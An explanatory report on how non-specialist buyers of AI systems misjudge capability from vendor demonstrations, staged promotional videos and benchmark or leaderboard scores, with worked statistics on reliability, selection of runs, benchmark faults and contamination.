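# How non-expert approvers misjudge AI capability from demonstrations and benchmark claims

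## What an approver sees and what good judgment would be

Hospitals, school districts, companies and city governments buy AI systems to write clinical notes, read scans, tutor pupils and answer questions from the public. The person who decides whether to buy such a system, deploy it or give it more responsibility is usually not an AI specialist. This report calls that non-specialist an *approver*. Approvers are often experts in another field. A chief medical officer can tell a good clinical note from a bad one but may have no idea how often a particular product will write a good one.

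Approvers get most of their information from the vendor. They watch a *demonstration*, in which the presenter chooses the cases the system works on. They read scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, and they listen to what the vendor tells them. Even when all of this is honest, it can leave an approver expecting far too much of a system, or too little. Research on these misjudgments comes from psychology, human-computer interaction and the study of procurement, and most of it concerns people who use AI rather than people who approve it.

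### What reaches the approver's desk

In 2024 McLeod Health, a non-profit group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, looked for an "ambient" AI tool, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, by Frost, Collier and colleagues (2026), who work for McLeod, describes the unusually careful purchase. Vendors processed 15 scripted consultations, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points, against 44 for vendor 2. Both firms then demonstrated their products inside the hospital's record system, on a single prearranged case. Of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both demonstrations, 90% preferred vendor 2. The technical reviewers agreed, and the leadership cancelled the side-by-side trial it had planned. They had reasonable grounds, since vendor 2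 also offered voice commands, chart summaries and help with billing. But nobody then measured whether vendor 2 served the doctors better than vendor 1 would have.

Other hospital buyers rely mainly on written documents. When groups of English hospitals chose AI tools for chest scans, each selection panel received between four and nine tenders. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) found that panel members struggled with long, technical documents that suppliers had barely adapted to local computer systems. Some members doubted that they could tell the tenders apart.

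School superintendents, who head American school districts, receive many sales pitches by email. Five of them shared the pitches they had received in one day for *The Ed Tech Email Flood* (Altavena, 2026), a total of 90 messages from 79 companies. Some districts run small trials of their own. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Sumner County, Tennessee, tried an AI reading tool for five days in one classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges.

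Evidence on company executives is thinner. The trade site CFOtech US reported a survey in which 46% of enterprise AI buyers said that a transparent explanation of how a product works raises their confidence in a supplier, while 41% named customer case studies and 37% technical benchmarks. At least in government, buyers can get much less information than they would like. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 standard information sheets that vendors had filled in for American public agencies. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and another listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Providing scores can also cause problems. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), City of Amsterdam staff said that raw scores would incline them to pick the top-scoring model, even where another would do the job as well and suit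 the city's values better.

### Capability, reliability and fitness for a use

*Capability* is what a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how often it does a task correctly across the cases and conditions it will meet. *Fitness for a particular use* is whether that reliability, and the kinds of mistakes the system makes, are good enough for a given job and setting, with the checks that staff will actually carry out.

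A model that solves a task once in ten tries has the capability, but its reliability on that task is only 10%. Engineers measure the two separately, using pass@k (the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). If the tries are independent, this model has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten and a one in ten billion chance of ten out of ten. Even a model that is right nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of getting through ten tries without a failure. One success in ten may be enough for a programmer whose computer can test each attempt automatically in seconds, but it is far too low for answering a hospital's telephone.

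This gap persists in recent systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps). The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and over two years accuracy improved a lot while reliability improved only a little. The paper uses "reliability" more broadly than the definition above, including consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and the severity of errors. For an approver, those properties belong under fitness, because they can't be seen in an average.

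Two tools for translating letters to parents might each get 900 letters out of 1,000 right. One always garbles the 100 letters in Somali and gets the rest right, while the other garbles one letter in ten at random. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by repeating a task, taking the share of successes p, and computing (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Averaged over all letters, the tool that fails on Somali scores 1 and the random one scores 0.64. A district that knows about the Somali problem can send those letters to a human translator and use the tool for the rest, whereas with the random tool someone has to check every letter. If the district doesn't know about the problem, the random tool may be preferable, because the other one garbles the letters to the same families every time.

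The severity of failures also matters, because a success rate counts a misplaced comma and a deleted file as one failure each. It also matters whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. For hospitals, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends asking for evidence from settings similar to the one where the system will be used.

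### Calibration, and telling good cases from bad

Good judgment of a system starts with *calibration*, which is how closely the accuracy someone expects from the system matches its actual accuracy. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, an approver who expected 95 was overconfident in it by 15 percentage points, and one who expected 60 was underconfident by 20.

Good judgment takes more than calibration. Suppose a system reads 100 referral letters and gets 76 of the 80 typed ones right but only 4 of the 20 handwritten ones. A manager who gives every letter an 80% chance of being read correctly is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which letters to check. If the manager instead gives typed letters a 95% chance and handwritten ones 20%, the estimates are just as well calibrated and also show which letters to hand to a person. Researchers call the ability to tell likely successes from likely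 failures *discrimination*.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to which answers are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and told its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as is typical in published results. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct answers. An approver who hears that a product "knows when it is unsure" should therefore ask how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction for people who take AI advice, separating the losses from relying on it too much or too little from the losses from failing to tell cases apart.

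### What the two errors cost

A hypothetical district office wants AI to answer parents' emails. If a clerk reads every draft before it goes out, a good draft saves 5 minutes and a bad one wastes 5. If the system sends its replies unread, a good reply saves 10 minutes, but a wrong one loses 190 minutes to complaints and repairs. The table uses these invented figures to show the minutes gained or lost per 100 emails.

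| True reliability | Clerk reads every draft | System sends replies unread |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −100 | −11,000 |
| 90% | +400 | −1,000 |
| 99% | +490 | +800 |

Approval saves time on average when the system's reliability exceeds the loss from an error divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. This threshold is 50% for the drafts (5 ÷ 10) and 95% for the unread replies (190 ÷ 200). An approver who mistakes a 90% system for a 99% one and lets it send replies unread loses 1,000 minutes per 100 emails. The same mistake about the drafts loses no time, because 90% is already above the threshold. An approver who mistakes the 90% system for a 40% one and refuses the drafts gives up 400 minutes per 100 emails. Refusing the unread replies would be the right decision, though based on a wrong estimate.

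The drafts column depends on the clerk catching the errors, which is doubtful because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. One cause of underestimation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Underestimation is also harder to notice than overestimation, because no one files incident reports about tools the hospital did not buy.

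### The inference behind an approval

An approver who has watched a system do a task well, and concludes that it will do the organisation's work well, relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The run was genuine: the system did the work itself, without hidden help or later editing.
2. The run was typical of the system's runs on that task.
3. The task was typical of the work the organisation will give it.
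4. The conditions will be the same: similar users, data, software and instructions.

The conclusion is that the system will work here. Each premise can fail while the others hold. An approver who thinks each premise has a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones hold should put the chance that all four are true at only about 66%. Drawing the same conclusion from a benchmark score requires the same premises, plus construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures.

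McLeod's purchase shows how much work it takes to support these premises. Vendors had to hand over their notes immediately, before they could edit them, which was strong evidence that the runs were genuine. The hospital wrote the scripts from common consultations and added difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient, so the tasks resembled the work. Fifteen consultations are better evidence of typical performance than one, but nobody repeated a consultation to check whether the same tool would write the same note twice.

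The evidence was weak because the pilot's conditions differed from those of the rollout. The hospital limited the 90-day pilot to physicians in the top 30% for documentation efficiency. Frost and colleagues analysed only 23 of the 49 clinicians who joined, leaving out those who had hardly used the tool. Among those 23, time spent on notes fell by 28%. The hospital then rolled the tool out to everyone, including slower and less willing doctors for whom it had no comparable figures.

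Some approvers see only a single polished run. Rabanser and colleagues point out that one success in a fixed setting gives no information about whether the agent would manage the same task tomorrow, or after someone rephrased the request. In their tests, most models coped well with injected software faults, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

People also tend to assume that a system that can do a hard task can do easy ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe performance as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in a picture. So the difficulty of a demonstrated task is a poor guide to whether the task was typical. The patients behind an accuracy figure may not be typical either, and *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* advises hospital purchasers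 to check which population the figures came from.

An approver can get evidence on particular premises. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists options ranging from a conventional vendor demonstration, through clinical scenarios written by the hospital, to a test deployment on site. The hospital's own scenarios help show whether the task is typical, but only the test deployment provides much evidence about conditions on site.

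### Users are not approvers

Most experiments on how people judge AI test users or paid volunteers, not approvers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. In a typical example, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans paid about $12 an hour estimated the chance that a model's answer was correct. Their estimates were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models tested are now old, so the size of the gap is out of date.

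Approvers are in a different position from the users in studies of reliance, who already have the tool. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Chen, 2025) separates reliance from the earlier question of whether people adopt a tool at all. In American schools, administrators select the tools and teachers use them, according to *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026). An approver may decide once for thousands of people, often in a committee and with a budget at stake, and may never see the individual errors that would correct a wrong impression.

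Results from study volunteers apply best to approvers who see the same evidence in the same form and lack the same knowledge. Reading an accuracy figure or judging a fluent explanation, for example, is much the same task in a boardroom as in an online study. Even then, it is safer to assume that an effect will have the same direction than that it will have the same size. Results apply poorly to approvers when they depend on volunteers getting feedback after every case or wanting to finish quickly.

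Some evidence from political science suggests that rank alone does little to change people's judgment. Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This evidence is limited because a comparison can miss a real difference when few officials take part, and because choosing software differs from making political choices.

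Officials can be optimistic too. *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers expected better results from development programmes than practitioners and researchers did. The policymakers were also more certain of their expectations, although they reported knowing the programmes less well. But officials can learn from evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay out of their own pockets for the results of policy evaluations, and that they changed their beliefs when they heard the results.

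## What a demonstration proves

A genuine, unedited run proves that an AI system can do the task in at least the case shown. If an approver doubted that software could draft a usable clinical note at all, one good note resolves that doubt. But the same run is weak evidence of reliability. How weak depends on how many attempts the presenter made before choosing this one, which the audience rarely learns.

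### Picking the best run

Suppose a vendor records ten attempts at a task and shows the best. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of failing all ten, so the vendor gets at least one good run about 97% of the time. A system that succeeds 95% of the time is practically certain to produce one, but the approver would see the same kind of clip from both systems.

Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. For the chosen clip, the ratio is 1.00 ÷ 0.97, or 1.03. An approver who thought the strong and weak systems equally likely before watching the clip should put the chance of the strong one at 51% afterward. A successful run that nobody selected has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, and should raise the same approver's estimate from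 50% to 76%.

Choosing which run to show can make much worse systems look presentable. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one good run in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Fifty attempts may take a software vendor an afternoon. The chosen clip is what engineers call a pass@k result (at least one success in k tries), presented without the value of k.

Editing can exaggerate a system's reliability even more than selection can. If a system gets each step of a five-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task only 33% of the time. But a vendor who films each step separately, up to five times, and joins the best takes has a 99.8% chance of producing a flawless film of a run that never happened.

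An approver who knows that vendors pick their best material can discount a demonstration, but the right discount depends on the number of attempts. A vendor whose product succeeds 95% of the time could show all ten runs and look good, so a refusal to show them is suspicious, though only mildly, because vendors of good products like short clips too.

### What ten clean runs leave open

Some vendors can show a string of successes with no failures. After n such trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, a quick estimate known as the *rule of three*.

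The rule follows from the probability that a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat anything with less than a 5% chance as implausible. The highest failure rate that gives n clean runs at least a 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For ten clean runs, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

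| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The hypothetical district office that wanted AI to answer parents' emails would save time by sending replies without checking them only if more than 95% were correct. It would need to see about 60 correct replies in a row to support that level of reliability. If one reply was wrong, it would need 93 replies in total, with the other 92 correct.

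These figures hold only if nobody has selected which trials to show and the trials resemble the real work. Ten successful runs chosen from forty do not support a 26% ceiling on the failure rate, and ten trials on near-copies of one email provide little more evidence than a single trial.

### Staged videos from Tesla, Google and Cognition

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car travelling from a driveway to an office car park. The on-screen text about the man in the driver's seat read, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." In a 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the car had made mistakes on test runs along the route and had hit a fence (Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). According to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, the car in the video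 stopped at red lights and pulled away at green ones, which the system could not then do. Engineers had also mapped the route in advance, according to a New York Times account that *Self-Driving Deception* summarises. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

Tesla's filing with California regulators is a rare record of the runs that a promotional film leaves out. Harris reports in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Tesla's test drivers took control back from the software 182 times in 550 miles during 2016. Nearly all of this driving took place over one long October weekend, "possibly during the filming of a promotional video". An account on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog is more definite that the driving was mainly for advertising, and puts 96% of the miles in three rainy days.

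That is one takeover every three miles. If takeovers came at random, about 4% of ten-mile drives would have none. The weekend's mileage was enough for about 50 such drives, and the chance that at least one would have no takeover is more than 80%. The real route may have been longer or shorter, and the takeovers were surely not random, but the estimate shows how a very unreliable car can still produce a flawless film.

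A video Google released in December 2023 appeared to show its new Gemini model watching live video and chatting aloud with a user. TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick* reports that the conversation had taken place in text, that the model had received still images, and that Google had sped up the responses and shortened some of them. The prompts in the video were also shorter than those Google published the same week in its own account, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). For a game of rock, paper, scissors, the typed prompt included the hint that it was a game. For a trick with a ball under three cups, staff first gave the model a notation for the ball's position and two worked examples. Chen adds that the model did not always get the cup trick right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

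Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Another executive posted footage of some of the short prompts working. So the video was evidence that Gemini could answer questions about still pictures with some typed help, but not that it could follow a live scene and keep up a conversation.

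In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an AI agent for programming, with a video in which Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown critiqued the video on YouTube the following month. The client had asked for instructions on running existing software on a cloud server, but Devin did not provide them. Several of the errors Devin was shown fixing were in files it had written itself. The video's description of the job and of what counted as finishing it was misleading, and a viewer who couldn't read the code had little chance of noticing.

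All three products later improved. By late 2022, Tesla was selling automated driving on city streets to customers across North America, though drivers still had to supervise it. In June 2025, it began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. Google's later guide, *Gemini Multimodal Prompting*, lists about 45 minutes of video with sound as acceptable input for Gemini. *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (Löber, 2026) describes building real-time conversation into an application.

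Devin's progress was slower at first. In January 2025, engineers at the research company Answer.AI reported that it had completed three of the 20 tasks they gave it. That July, Goldman Sachs said it would try Devin alongside its own developers, which shows a customer was interested but not how often Devin succeeds. An approver who catches a vendor staging a video has good reason to distrust the vendor's next claim, but has learned little about how good the product will be in two years.

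### One perfect ride and 271 million miles

An honest demonstration can also leave an expert too optimistic. Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014 in an early car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. He thought then that the product was very close. He now describes the years that followed as a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

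He could not have learned from the ride how much work remained. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If the ride covered 20 miles, an average human driver would complete it without an injury crash 99.99% of the time, and a car that had such crashes a hundred times as often would still do so more than 99% of the time.

Settling the question took an enormous amount of driving. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of the earlier miles and used a broader measure, counting any crash serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis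 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles overall, against 4.06 for people. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin.

Even this record has gaps. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. It also leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

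On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to one restriction. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market that had them but continued its service on city streets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

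The crash figures are for surface streets, so the pause does not cast doubt on them. It does show that we may learn almost nothing about one kind of driving from very strong evidence about another. A passenger impressed by a ride through San Francisco might assume that the car can stay on the correct side of a line of traffic cones. This would be *human projection*, the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for AI.

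### Whether curated examples change what people believe

The arithmetic shows that a chosen clip carries little information about reliability, but only experiments can show whether people give it too much weight. Two experiments are relevant, though both tested volunteers rather than approvers, and neither used a sales demonstration.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) analysed responses from 111 people who had reviewed a simulated system for identifying insects and spiders. Everyone saw the same 40 images, and the system had labelled 19 of them (47.5%) correctly. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first and half saw all the errors first. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, while the others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about the subject.

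The order in which people saw correct and incorrect labels changed trust only among those with the training. Those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average. At the end, 11 of the 27 said that they did not trust it at all, and only 8 reported any increase in trust as the labels improved. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 said that their trust had started high and then fallen. The novices overestimated the system's accuracy in either order. Nourani and colleagues suggest that they couldn't recognise the errors.

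A chief medical officer watching a system write clinical notes is like the trained participants, but may be more like the novices when the product is billing software. Adding some failures to the demonstration will not help a novice unless somebody points them out. A flawless demonstration leaves an expert where the trained participants were after the nineteenth image, before the errors came. Those participants corrected their first impression when they saw the errors, but an approver may have already signed the contract by the time errors appear.

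The second experiment gives less support to the idea that good examples inflate trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess an AI system that classifies skin lesions. During the introduction, one group saw no examples, a second saw two "positive" ones, a third saw two "negative" ones and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the system's prediction a lot. Everyone then judged 15 cases from one of five sets.

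Positive and negative examples did not differ in their effect on trust or on how closely trust matched the system's performance. Compared with no examples, only the warning about distorted photographs made a fairly consistent difference, and only in ratings of individual cases. The set of cases people saw mattered more, accounting for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched performance, while the introduction added about 3%.

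Part of that 31% comes from how the researchers measured the match, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance. Several of the performance measures differed between sets, so the distances would have differed too, even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the raw trust ratings the gap was much narrower, with the set of cases accounting for about 6% of the variation and the introduction for 5%.

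This null result is a reason to be cautious about saying that curated examples mislead people. Two hand-picked examples, shown briefly before a longer series of cases, may do very little. But the experiment compared "positive" examples, in which the system was confident in its prediction, with "negative" ones, in which it was not, whether or not the predictions were right. It therefore did not test successes against failures. Participants also knew the system's overall accuracy, which viewers of a sales clip often don't, and they went on to see 15 more cases. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that none exists. The case against relying on chosen clips therefore rests mainly on how little information they contain, and much less on evidence that they persuade people.

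### Making a demonstration informative

Karpathy told Patel that he is unimpressed by demos, especially ones prepared in advance, and that being able to interact with the system makes a demo only "a bit better". An approver can improve a demo most by supplying the test cases. For example, a school district could draw 20 emails at random from last month's inbox, remove the names, and withhold the emails from the vendor until the session starts. Random selection matters because staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose memorable ones, and a system may do much better or worse on those than on routine work.

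Before the session, the approver should also fix the number of attempts and write down what will count as a success, which would have exposed the problem with Devin's Upwork job. Every attempt should be counted, including those that crash or that the presenter wants to restart. The session should run live, or in one continuous recording at normal speed, with any hints or corrections from the vendor's staff visible. Someone who can recognise a wrong answer has to mark the results, since the novices in Nourani and colleagues' experiment could see 21 errors and still overestimate the system.

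Twenty cases handled this way are enough to tell a poor system from a good one. A system that succeeds 30% of the time will get about 6 right, and one that succeeds 95% of the time will get about 19. But twenty cases are too few to tell a good system from a very good one. The 95% system will get 18 or more right 92% of the time, but a system that succeeds 85% of the time will score that high 40% of the time. If the decision depends on that difference, the approver needs hundreds of cases, which in practice means a trial on site.

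## What a benchmark score or leaderboard rank proves

A benchmark avoids two weaknesses of a sales demonstration. It has hundreds of cases instead of a handful, and every vendor's system is tested on the same ones. But a score of 80% does not mean that a system will get 80% of an organisation's work right. Its meaning depends on the choices of the people who built and ran the test.

### How testers produce a score

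The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because researchers have examined it closely. It contains 500 problems, mostly faults that users reported in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) and that human programmers later fixed. A model receives the user's report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix.

The choice of tasks limits what a score can measure. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the benchmark's tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django, and that about 90% of all the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known code, but an approver can infer little from it about whether the model could design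 a new payroll system.

Testers then write the instructions and run the model inside a *scaffold*, software that lets it search files, edit them and run programs. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap in early 2025 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved more than 32% of them, while Epoch AI measured 11%. The product an approver buys may not include either set of tools.

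Testers also decide how many attempts a model gets and how long it may work. Some SWE-bench scaffolds generate several repairs and submit the most promising one, which raises the score and the cost. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lets a model use up to a million tokens (fragments of words) per problem. A product that has to answer customers within seconds can't do that much work for each answer.

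A score also depends on the grader. On FrontierMath, a program checks the final answer and awards one point or none. SWE-bench runs software tests that the model can't see to check that the fault is fixed and everything else still works. In benchmarks of AI agents, another AI model often plays the customer or the judge. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects examples of what can go wrong. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks, AI judges made arithmetic mistakes, and success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

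Finally, the testers count the passes and divide by the number of tasks. This average gives a five-minute repair the same weight as a four-hour one, and it doesn't show which kinds of task the model failed. It also has *sampling error*, because a different set of tasks could have given a different score by chance. With 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, even if the testers did everything else perfectly.

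Caban argues that losses at these stages compound. If the tasks keep 70% of the information about the ability, the simulated customers keep 80% of that and the grader keeps 75% of what remains, the final score keeps only 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb and could not measure the grader's share for any of the benchmarks examined, so the calculation is useful as a warning but not as an estimate.

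### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to, and it is hard to judge from the test alone. One check is to compare scores with an independent judgment of the same ability. For SWE-bench Verified, the obvious judges are *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a comparison. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. For the main analysis, the maintainers decided whether they would merge (accept into the project) changes that had already passed the benchmark's automated tests.

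The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect strictness or chance rather than bad code. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The average score from the automated tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' average. Some rejected changes were clumsy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault. METR got a very similar result with a more lenient standard, which counted any change the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

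The study judges a model's first attempt by the standard for finished code. Human programmers normally get comments on a rejected change and try again, but the models could not. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic, but they also ignored the models' failure to write tests, which made the review easier to pass.

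This gap matters less to an approver if an engineer will review each change and send it back with comments, because the study allowed no second attempt and is therefore too pessimistic for that use. If the changes will go straight into a working system, only the first attempt counts, and the benchmark score is much too optimistic.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A score is also less reliable when the test contains mistakes or the model was trained on the answers. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, its solutions or close variants of either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students an exam in advance. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw it.

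Two organisations published large audits of their own or recommended benchmarks in 2026. The table shows how many faulty tasks they found.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 500, of which OpenAI audited 138 | 82, or 59% of those audited |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | 731 | 200 by one method, 249 by another (27% and 34%) |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | 350 | 147 (42%) |

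The 59% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Faulty tasks are most likely to be found in that group. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated the share at 5% to 10% the year before.

Many of the faults caused correct work to fail. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. Contamination also helps more on tasks like this, because a model that has seen the original repair can use the required name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning an unstated requirement and the software version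 that had introduced it.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem. This shows that the answers had leaked, but not how much the leak raised scores. Removing exact copies from the training data may not solve the problem. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can also give an answer away. They found that several models sometimes did better on garbled versions of test questions than on the complete originals, and suggest that scattered clues had triggered memorized answers. However, the test used only 100 questions, and seeing several rewordings of a question might help a model even without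 contamination.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some task descriptions left out requirements or were misleading. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

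Faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so an approver can't correct for them by adding 30 points to every score. The best model had passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so even if the model passed all of them, it also passed at least 56 faulty ones.

A flawed benchmark can mislead people more about what AI can do than about how models compare. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose but the ranking stayed much the same. The old scores had understated the models' ability in mathematics.

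### How to climb a leaderboard

A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of AI systems by benchmark scores or users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into points, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A 50-point lead means voters would choose the higher-ranked model over the other about 57% of the time, excluding ties.

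Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how precise leaderboard scores are by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operators they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the difference between two independent scores had a margin of about 30 points (√(21² + 21²)). The measured gap of 17 points was therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from −13 to +47 points. The true gap was zero, but an approver who saw only the ranks would have put one copy five places above the other.

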